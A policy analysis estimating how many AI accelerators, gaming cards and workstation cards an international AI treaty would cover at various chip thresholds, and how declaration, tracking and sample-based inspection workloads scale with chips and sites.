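# How many chips an AI treaty would cover at different thresholds, and the inspection work that follows

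## What a chip threshold decides and how chips are measured

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. Training sets a model's internal numbers by passing large amounts of data through it, and for the most capable models it uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The agreement must specify which chips it covers. Its coverage threshold is the level of performance, memory or cluster size at which its obligations begin. A high threshold covers chips that are almost entirely in large data centers, while a low one also covers the graphics cards in offices and homes.

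### Why agreements regulate chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans training runs above a fixed amount of arithmetic. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. Some drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The arithmetic used in training is easier to define and count.

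Chips give governments a way to enforce such a ban. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but an accelerator (a chip built for AI arithmetic and sold for data centers) is a physical object that very few companies can make. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, three companies make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of accelerators in 2025. A treaty body that monitored these few companies could record almost every new accelerator as it left the factory.

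The supply chain does not determine which chips a treaty should cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and points out that an agreement must specify the chip types it tracks. The paper's own analysis covers only accelerators and leaves consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to further research.

No clear boundary separates AI chips from other chips, as Scher and colleagues accept. A laptop's graphics processor performs the same multiplications and additions as an H100, only far fewer per second. An agreement without any threshold would cover phones and office computers. If the threshold is very high, a violator can assemble many slower chips that nobody has to report.

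The right threshold also changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. They argue that at this rate ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore propose restricting algorithm research as well as chips. Without limits on that research, any fixed threshold would cover less and less of the risk.

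### Operations, speed and total processing performance

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Agreements use both measures. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above a stated total, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP depending on the proposal. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

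Speed depends on how long the numbers are. A 16-bit number occupies sixteen binary digits and an 8-bit number eight, and as a rough rule, halving the length doubles the speed. Every accelerator therefore has several peak speeds, and a limit in FLOP per second means little without a stated bit length. US export controls deal with this by multiplying speed by bit length. The definition of total processing performance (TPP) appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs those controls:

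TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. The H100 performs 494.5 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations:

2 × 494.5 × 16 = 989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the H100's speed doubles to about 1,979 trillion operations per second while the bit length halves, so the TPP barely changes.

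The US rule counts only dense arithmetic. Chip makers often also advertise a higher speed for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. Tom's Hardware's *Intel launches Gaudi 3 accelerator for AI* lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Using that figure in the formula would give a TPP of about 31,700, twice the correct value (author's calculation: 3,958 × 8). Where a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value applies. The formula uses the best speeds that the manufacturer claims in its brochures, so TPP can overstate what a chip achieves in use.

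### Two meanings of "H100-equivalent"

Adding up chips of different speeds requires a common unit, and most analysts use the H100. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The public estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerators delivered worldwide, divide each chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. The MIRI draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824.

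Epoch AI expects the choice to make no difference in most cases, because speed usually doubles when bit length halves. Some recent accelerators break that pattern. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists Amazon's Trainium3 at 2,517 trillion operations per second at 8 bits but only 671 trillion at 16. Intel (2025) lists its Gaudi 3 at 1,678 trillion in both formats. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists Nvidia's B300 at 13,500 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, and Nvidia gives a matching total for a server with eight of the chips.

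| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillions per second) | 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed (Epoch AI) | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed (MIRI draft) | H100-equivalents by highest TPP (MIRI draft, US rule for TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,517 | 671 | 1.27 | 0.68 | 1.27 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,678 | 1,678 | 0.85 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
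| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 3.41 |

*The last three columns are the author's calculations: each chip's speed or TPP divided by the H100's. The B300's 16-bit speed is the author's figure, half its 8-bit speed.*

The Trainium3 is one and a half times as fast as the Gaudi 3 at 8-bit precision, but the Gaudi 3 is two and a half times as fast at 16-bit precision. The choice of measure therefore affects who has duties under a treaty. A threshold set at the H100's TPP would cover the Trainium3, while one set at the H100's 16-bit speed would exempt it.

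The wording of the MIRI draft leaves more room for dispute. It specifies the FP16 format, but the Gaudi 3 reaches its full 16-bit speed only in a related format, BF16. Tom's Hardware lists its FP16 speed as 459 trillion operations per second, which would make it 0.46 of an H100 (author's calculation: 459 ÷ 989). Published speeds also vary. Kaplan (2024), in slides for Intel, gave the Gaudi 3's speed as 1,835 trillion, 9% above the later figure, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* puts the B300 at 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations, 11% above Nvidia's number. A workable agreement would need an annex that fixes one speed for each chip model.

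Older and newer estimates may not match either. The earlier Epoch AI article *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) counted H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed, whereas Epoch AI's fall 2026 data on AI developers use 8-bit speed. Below, total computing power is in 8-bit H100-equivalents and thresholds on single chips are in TPP, unless stated otherwise.

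A chip's peak speed is an imperfect guide to its usefulness under any of these definitions. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6-fold. US regulators now use memory bandwidth alongside TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

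### Shipments and the installed base

Shipments are the chips that makers deliver in a given period. The installed base is the stock that still works, which equals past shipments minus retirements. A treaty applies to the installed base, but the public data mostly describe shipments. Epoch AI counts accelerators once they are delivered and ready to install, and does not subtract retired chips. It infers many of its figures from revenue and prices, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two.

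Accelerator retirements matter little so far. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia accelerator at three to six years, and the computing power that makers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that pace had held throughout, accelerators more than three years old would make up about 6% of all computing power ever shipped, and those more than six years old about 0.4% (author's calculation: four doublings in 36 months leave 1/16, and eight in 72 months leave 1/256). They would make up a larger share of chips by number, because older chips are slower.

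For products with flat sales, however, many of the units shipped are no longer in use. If a card lasts five years and sells in equal numbers every year, ten years of shipments add up to twice the installed base (author's calculation). Correcting for retired cards therefore matters more as the threshold moves down toward consumer hardware.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, broken and surplus AI chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction. A register kept this way would stay closer to cumulative shipments than to the number of usable chips.

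### Declaration, tracking and inspection

Covered chips are subject to declaration, tracking and inspection. A declaration is a report by a state or owner of which chips it holds and where. Tracking means keeping a record of each chip's location and owner from factory to disposal. An inspection checks, on site or remotely, that declared chips are where they should be and that their owners use them as declared. The MIRI draft contains all three. States would file a register within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and admit inspectors, who would at first have ongoing physical access.

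The amount of paperwork declarations require depends more on the number of owners than on the number of chips. As a rough comparison, the US Bureau of Industry and Security estimates that an export license application takes 29.7 minutes and an electronic export filing takes 3 minutes. If a treaty declaration took as long as a license application, it would take 0.18 seconds per chip for a data center with 10,000 identical accelerators (author's calculation: 29.7 × 60 ÷ 10,000) and about half an hour for the owner of a single card.

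Tracking adds a small cost each time a chip changes hands, so it costs little for accelerators that go from the factory to one data center and much more for cards that people resell. Inspection requires trained staff to travel or maintain monitoring equipment, and its cost depends mainly on the number of sites. Inspectors need not test every chip. For example, the US rule on exports to China lets an independent laboratory check a representative sample from each batch.

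### How long a training run takes

One formula connects the number of chips to the training they make possible:

training time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips sustain. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Scher and colleagues apply this arithmetic to 16 H100s working at 8 bits and 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic:

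10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The draft requires approval for training runs at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and bans training altogether at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The same chips would take two years to reach the higher level. Using 16-bit numbers would double the time to reach either level.

The formula also gives the number of chips needed to meet a fixed deadline. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 90 days under the same assumptions takes about 130 H100s. About 430 chips with a TPP just under 4,800, each performing slightly less than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, could do it in the same time (author's calculations: 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ [speed × 0.5 × 7.776 million seconds]). The second figure is probably too low, since utilization tends to fall as more chips have to exchange data. Even so, a threshold on single chips makes a forbidden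 training run more cumbersome but does not prevent it.

### Five candidate thresholds

The thresholds to compare run from the fastest data-center chips down to gaming cards, and the last one regulates groups of chips:

- The H100 line is a TPP of 15,824, which covers the H100 and anything more powerful.
- The export-control line is a TPP of 4,800, taken from the US rule, which adds slower data-center chips.
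- A memory line depends on the gigabytes of memory attached to a chip, and it brings in workstation cards that a limit on speed alone could miss.
- A gaming-card line is low enough to cover graphics cards in home computers.
- A cluster limit applies to any set of linked chips whose combined power exceeds a fixed amount, which the MIRI draft sets at 16 H100-equivalents.

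## How many chips of each kind exist

Governments keep no public register of AI chips, and most makers report revenue but not the number of chips they sold. Any count of accelerators is therefore an estimate. The accelerator figures below rely on Epoch AI's sales database, the most detailed public source. The gaming card figures rely on market researchers' shipment counts, and the workstation card figure is a rough calculation from revenue and price.

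### How Epoch AI turns revenue into chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales database uses one basic calculation for Nvidia, the largest maker:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing × share earned by the chip model ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI takes each chip type's share of that revenue mostly from executives' comments to investors, and chip prices from press and analyst reports. For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation of chips in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At Epoch AI's price of $37,000 per chip, that is about 297,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about two-thirds of those chips, or roughly 198,000, belong to the last calendar quarter of that year (author's calculations). Epoch AI's own estimate is 201,198, with a 90% interval from about 172,000 to 235,000.

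Reports put the price of an H100 anywhere from $20,000 to $40,000, depending on the date, the buyer and how much of the server was included. Sales figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. Huang announced in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold four million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China, along with six million Blackwell dies, or three million chips at two dies each. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips.

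The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is 6.84 million in the model and 7 million in Huang's figures. They cancel less in computing power, because Epoch AI counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100-equivalents. (It uses the version sold in full racks, which is about 10% faster than a standalone chip.) Huang's figures imply 11.6 million H100-equivalents, and the model's imply 10.7 million, or 7% less (author's calculations, in millions: 4 + 3 × 2.53, and 4.3 + 2.54 × 2.53).

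Estimating the number of Google's accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), takes more steps because Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom at prices that neither company publishes. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year, and 65–70% of that came from custom processors. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get its price. For example, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 if Broadcom keeps 60% of the price.

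The last step divides Google's spending among TPU models, based largely on conversations with industry experts. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions, mainly to reflect faster moves to new models. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%. An error in the assumed mix of models can greatly distort the estimate of computing power while barely changing the chip count.

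Epoch AI has no revenue model for Amazon or Huawei. Its main evidence for Amazon's Trainium2 is the company's statement in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million of the chips. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI combines outside estimates. Those for 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), and Epoch AI settled on 800,000.

### About 20 million accelerators by late 2025

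Epoch AI's table of late January 2026 lists accelerator sales by model and quarter from January 2022. The data end in September 2025 for AMD, around the end of October for Nvidia and Google, and in December for Amazon and Huawei. The table totals 20.68 million accelerators, with computing power equivalent to 18.08 million H100s (author's sum).

That total is too high because the January table included 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, a number Epoch AI cut to 1.4 million in March after Amazon's statement. The corrected total is 19.58 million accelerators, or 17.34 million H100-equivalents.

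| Maker | Chip | Units (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | 0.94 | 2.37 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia | B200 and B100 | 1.60 | 4.05 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia | H100 and H200 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia | H800 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia | H20 | 1.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia | A100 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia | A800 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
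| Google | TPU v7 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 2.33 |
| Google | TPU v6e | 2.26 | 2.10 | 0.93 |
| Google | TPU v5p | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Google | TPU v5e | 2.36 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Google | TPU v4 and v4i | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Amazon | Trainium1 and Inferentia | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Huawei | Ascend 910B | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
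| AMD | MI350X and MI355X | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.38 |
| AMD | MI300X and MI325X | 0.58 | 0.77 | 1.32 |
| AMD | MI300A | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| AMD | MI250X | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | **Total** | **19.58** | **17.34** | **0.89** |

*Author's sums of Epoch AI's median estimates, with the March 2026 correction to Trainium2. Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China under US export rules. Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

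The most powerful kinds of accelerator account for a much larger share of computing power than of chips. Nvidia's Blackwells (the B200, B100 and B300) make up 13% of the accelerators and 37% of the computing power, while Google's TPU v5e makes up 12% of the accelerators but less than 3% of the computing power. Moving a treaty's threshold among the weaker accelerators will therefore change the number of chips covered far more than the computing power covered.

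The table omits Nvidia sales before 2022, Google sales before late 2022 and sales from the other three makers before 2024, when Epoch AI believes those three accounted for less than 10% of production. It also omits smaller makers, including China's Cambricon, which Epoch AI has since added. Amazon's Trainium3 is missing too, and Morgan Stanley expected about 180,000 of those chips in 2025.

Epoch AI also rounds sales of Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-center card, down to zero. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, that would be 200,000 to 300,000 cards (author's calculation).

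Subtracting retired chips would lower the total only slightly. If every A100 and A800 in the table had already failed, the number of chips would fall by 5% and their combined computing power by 2% (author's calculation).

### The margin of error on the total

Each Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei row has its own 90% interval. A price that is too high in one quarter is probably too high in the next, so the errors may not cancel out, and it is safer to add up the low ends and the high ends separately for each maker. This gives 7.9 to 11.4 million chips for Nvidia, 3.9 to 7.7 million for Google, 1.0 to 1.6 million for Huawei and 0.6 to 1.1 million for AMD.

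The Amazon rows have no intervals. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% for Trainium2 and puts the older chips at 200,000 to 1 million, for a total of 1.5 to 2.5 million. The sum above uses 1 million for the older chips, the top of their range.

If the errors in the five makers' estimates are independent, the total is between 17 and 22 million accelerators, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. If all five estimates are wrong in the same direction, the range widens to 15 to 24 million accelerators. These ranges are the author's calculations, and the narrower ones use the square root of the sum of the makers' squared errors. Even the narrower range for accelerators spans about 5 million chips, more than all the H100s and H200s ever sold.

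### Growth up to September 2026

The stock has grown considerably since that table. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales are doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Those sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 arrived. Epoch AI's earlier trend, published with the January table, was 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), but it started in 2022 and so included the 2023 surge.

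There are two ways to update the total. The first applies the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to the corrected table's 12.2 million H100-equivalents for June 2025, which would give about 32 million by June 2026. The second starts from the 16.0 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 and adds later sales, assuming that quarterly sales grow at You's rate from 3.7 million in the third quarter of 2025. This would give 34 million for June 2026 and 43 million for the end of September 2026 (author's calculations: sales of 4.7, 5.9, 7.4 and 9.3 million in the four quarters after September 2025).

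The error in the starting total carries over to the September figure, which could be anywhere from 38 to 49 million even if the growth rate is exactly right. About 63% of that computing power would be less than a year old, so a treaty body that began recording chips at the factory would soon have most of the world's computing power on record, even if its records of older chips were incomplete.

Chip numbers grow more slowly than computing power because each generation is faster. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up 65% on the quarter before. The quarter ended on August 2 (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). The TPUs shipped that quarter averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each, compared with 0.55 for all the TPUs in the table above (author's calculations).

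The average accelerator sold in the third quarter of 2025, across all makers, was equivalent to 1.5 H100s. If that average held for the next twelve months, makers sold about 18 million chips. If it rose immediately to 2.5, they sold about 11 million. Adding the 18.5 million sold by September 2025 gives 29 to 37 million accelerators by September 2026 (author's calculation). This range does not account for the error in the 2025 total.

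Analysts' forecasts point to a similar number. The financial firm Fubon put Nvidia's 2026 output at 8.2 million data-center chips, according to TechSpot. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives a projection of 4.3 million TPUs for the year. That total would be hard to reach, since Broadcom would have to keep raising its shipments by about 65% every quarter until December just to get close (author's calculation: 0.49 + 0.80 + 1.32 + two-thirds of 2.18 ≈ 4.1 million). Together, the forecasts for these two makers add up to 12.5 million chips in one year.

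These figures include few, if any, of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. Nvidia had started shipping them by the fall, but Epoch AI found no Rubin revenue in the company's accounts up to July 2026. If Rubin sells as fast as Blackwell did, a projection from the current trend could soon be too low.

### Where the accelerators are

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where they went next. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The American share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

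China has about 18% of the world's accelerators but only about 10% of their computing power. The average accelerator in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average accelerator elsewhere (author's calculation: 10/18 ÷ 90/82 = 0.51). 何 attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on slower chips. Inspectors in China would have to account for nearly twice as many chips per unit of computing power as inspectors elsewhere.

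The sales table supports this. The Ascends and the three models Nvidia made for China add up to 3.0 million chips, which is 15% of the chips in the table and 6% of the computing power (author's calculation). Both shares are lower than those from customs records, perhaps partly because the table doesn't show how many ordinary A100s went to China before the US restricted them.

### Who owns them

Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip owners uses analysts' estimates and the companies' own investment figures to divide that share among them. For most of 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

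These shares fit Meta's announcement in January 2024 that it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Hopper sales. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. On this basis, it found that Google held more AI computing power than any other owner at the end of 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to an owner. Their total of 20.2 million is within the margin of error of the 19.6 million above. The other 4.5 million accelerators, or 22%, have no known owner, and most of them are probably Nvidia chips. The table lists 7.7 million Nvidia chips, excluding the models made for China. Customers outside the top five account for 40–50% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so they bought 3.1 to 3.9 million of these chips (author's calculation).

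"Traced" here means only that an estimate attributes the chips to a company. Epoch AI's method assigns Microsoft a percentage of Nvidia's revenue and converts it to a number of chips. It doesn't provide serial numbers or addresses, so a treaty body would still need to learn from Microsoft where the chips are. Untraced chips would be harder to locate because the treaty body would first have to find out whom to ask.

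### Gaming cards

The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted 12.5 million add-in boards, the graphics cards that plug into desktop computers, shipped in the second quarter of 2026, and about 47 million in the year to June 2026. Card makers shipped more boards in that quarter than the number of accelerators Nvidia sold in almost four years.

The 47 million add-in boards may include some workstation cards, which use the same physical format, so adding a separate workstation figure could count those cards twice. The boards probably include few of the accelerators in the table above, since most of those reach customers inside complete servers. The figure excludes gaming laptops because their graphics chips are soldered in place.

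If sales averaged 40 million cards a year and each card lasts five years, the installed base would be 200 million. A life of four to six years gives a range of 160 to 240 million. Sales of 47 million a year would give 235 million over five years, but that is probably too high because sales were weaker in 2023 and 2024 (author's calculations). Many of these are slow cards that no plausible threshold would cover.

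### Workstation cards

Workstation cards are graphics cards for engineers, designers and film studios, and some carry far more memory than a gaming card. Nvidia reported about $1.9 billion of revenue from professional visualization, the business that sells them, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At an average price of $1,000, that is about 1.9 million cards a year. The average is a guess, since prices run from a few hundred dollars to several thousand. The estimate would be 3.8 million cards at an average of $500 and just under 1 million at $2,000.

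If the cards last five years and sales were steady, between 5 and 19 million are in use, with a middle value of about 9.5 million (author's calculations). The revenue used for this estimate includes chips for mobile workstations, which are not cards, and this raises the estimate. It also leaves out the cards that AMD and Intel sell, which lowers it.

| Population | Date | Number | Range | Basis |
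|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold since 2022 | Late 2025 | 19.6 million | 17–22 million | Sum of Epoch AI's estimates |
| Accelerators sold since 2022 | September 2026 | About 33 million | 29–37 million | Author's projection |
| Computing power of accelerators sold since 2022 | Late 2025 | 17.3 million H100-equivalents | 15–20 million | Sum of Epoch AI's estimates |
| Computing power of accelerators sold since 2022 | September 2026 | About 43 million H100-equivalents | 38–49 million | Author's projection |
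| Add-in boards shipped in a year | Year to June 2026 | 47 million | None published | Jon Peddie Research |
| Add-in boards in use | Mid-2026 | About 200 million | 160–240 million | Author's estimate from shipments |
| Workstation cards shipped in a year | Year to January 2025 | About 1.9 million | 1–3.8 million | Author's estimate from revenue |
| Workstation cards in use | January 2025 | About 9.5 million | 5–19 million | Author's estimate from revenue |

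*The range for accelerators in September 2026 reflects only the uncertainty about how fast the average new chip is.*

### Checking a declaration against the totals

The best public estimate of how many accelerators exist is too imprecise to show whether states have declared enough of them for a treaty to work. If all states had declared their accelerators in late 2025 and the total had been 17.5 million, it would have been 2 million below the best estimate but still within the margin of error, so the declarations could have been complete. Much smaller gaps would matter to a treaty. One percent of the estimated total is about 196,000 average accelerators. Together, they have about 1,300 times the computing power of the 130 H100s that could carry out a 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP training run in 90 days (author's calculation).

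An outside estimate that is too high can also make an honest owner look as if it is hiding chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the size of two data centers and assumptions about Amazon's other sites. A month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Under a treaty, inspectors with only the outside estimate might have searched for 1.1 million chips that did not exist. Epoch AI later redid the calculation from data-center evidence and got a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, which includes Amazon's figure but is too wide to confirm it.

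Makers' sales records would remove most of this error. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and to which customers, even though the public does not. If a treaty obliged the few large makers to hand over their shipment records, inspectors could compare declarations with a count instead of an estimate. The count would mainly miss chips that changed hands after the first sale.

Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal some smuggled chips. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At $35,000 per accelerator, a typical price for an H100 with its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 91,000 chips (this report's calculation). Some of the servers may have had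 no accelerators, and trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Still, a discrepancy of this size would be too small to notice in the world total, since it is less than 0.5% of it.

Neither kind of check is available for gaming cards today. The low and high estimates of cards in use differ by 80 million, about four times the 2025 accelerator total, and card makers have no record of who owns a card after a shop sells it. A state could leave a million cards out of its declaration without contradicting any published number.

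## How inspection work grows with the number of chips and sites

The work of declaration grows with the number of chips, that of tracking with sales and resales, and that of inspection with the number of sites:

yearly work = (register entries × time per entry) + (transfers × time per transfer) + (visits × time per visit)

A lower threshold can double the number of covered chips with little extra work if the added chips are in buildings that inspectors already visit. If they are scattered across thousands of small sites, the lower threshold can multiply the work while covering little more computing power.

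### Registers and transfers

Most published proposals contain all three parts. Of the eight proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten, seven include a register of chip locations, six include tracking of chips from production, and seven include on-site inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds a chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers.

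Filing declarations for the register would take 1,000 sites about 2,000 hours a year in total, whether each site holds 100 chips or 100,000. This assumes that each site files one list every 90 days, as the MIRI draft requires, and that each filing takes 29.7 minutes, the same as for a US export license application (author's calculation: 1,000 × 4 × 29.7 ÷ 60).

The work of recording transfers depends on how many chips are sold together. Koopmanschap and Barten propose following each new accelerator through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation, which makes four records per chip. The forecasts for Nvidia and Google add up to 12.5 million chips in 2026. If the chips move in consignments of 1,000, each stage needs only one record per consignment. If each record takes 3 minutes, as a US electronic export filing does, the records would take 2,500 hours a year. Recording the resale of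 a million chips one at a time would take 50,000 hours, twenty times as long (author's calculations: 12,500 consignments × 4 × 3 minutes, and 1,000,000 × 3 minutes).

### The sampling rule

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of checking a random sample of AI chips. An inspector picks a serial number from the register and asks the owner to produce that chip. A matching number shows that the owner has not secretly resold the chip. The inspector then reads the chip's activity logs and looks for signs of tampering.

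The arithmetic is much older. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has long used one formula to decide how many containers to examine. For chips it works as follows. A register lists N chips, d of them are missing, and inspectors draw n at random. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of landing in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping it. If d is small compared with N, the chance that all d escape is close to

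(1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>

Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives

n ≈ N × [1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>]

In the IAEA's manual (1982), d is the amount of material whose loss inspectors want to detect, divided by the average amount in one container. In one worked example, there are 12,000 containers with 20 kilograms of uranium each, and inspectors want to detect a loss of 1,500 kilograms. A thief would have to empty 75 containers to take that much, so d is 75. With a 5% chance of missing the loss (β), the formula gives 470 checks.

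The formula gives a slightly larger sample than the exact probability requires. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the excess is at most three checks in any case that matters for nuclear inspections.

A register of 7.7 million chips would cover about as many accelerators as the late-2025 sales table lists at or above the H100 line. If 10,000 of those chips were missing and β were 5%, inspectors would need 2,307 checks. A register of 15.5 million chips would need 4,643. If only 1,000 chips were missing, both numbers would rise tenfold (author's calculations). At β = 5%, the required sample is roughly three times N/d, so it is proportional to the size of the register and inversely proportional to the number of missing chips. Accepting a 1% risk instead of 5% would raise the 2,307 checks to about 3,550.

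### How many missing chips matter

A treaty has to choose d, and should base it on the training it forbids. The MIRI draft bans training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which 130 H100s can complete in 90 days. Ten thousand missing H100s would finish such a run in 28 hours.

| Missing H100s (d) | Training they could do in 90 days (FLOP) | Checks for 7.7 million declared chips | Checks for 15.5 million declared chips |
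|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 23,000 | 46,400 |
| 130 | 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 175,000 | 353,000 |

*Author's calculations, with β = 5%, 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization.*

A sample of 2,300 chips therefore suits an agreement aimed at runs near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. To enforce the limit in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to examine one chip in 44, or a larger share if the missing chips were faster than an H100. That may be one reason the draft gives inspectors permanent access instead of relying on samples.

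Splitting the missing chips among several owners does not help a cheater if inspectors sample every owner at the same rate. The IAEA manual tests this on a fuel plant with seven groups of material. In its three examples, the cheater spreads the theft of 1,500 kilograms over three or five groups. The chance of escaping notice in a single group is sometimes above 80%, but the chance of escaping in all of them is between 4% and 5%. To detect 10,000 missing chips (d = 10,000), inspectors would check 0.03% of each owner's chips, so a company with 100,000 chips would face 30 checks (author's calculation).

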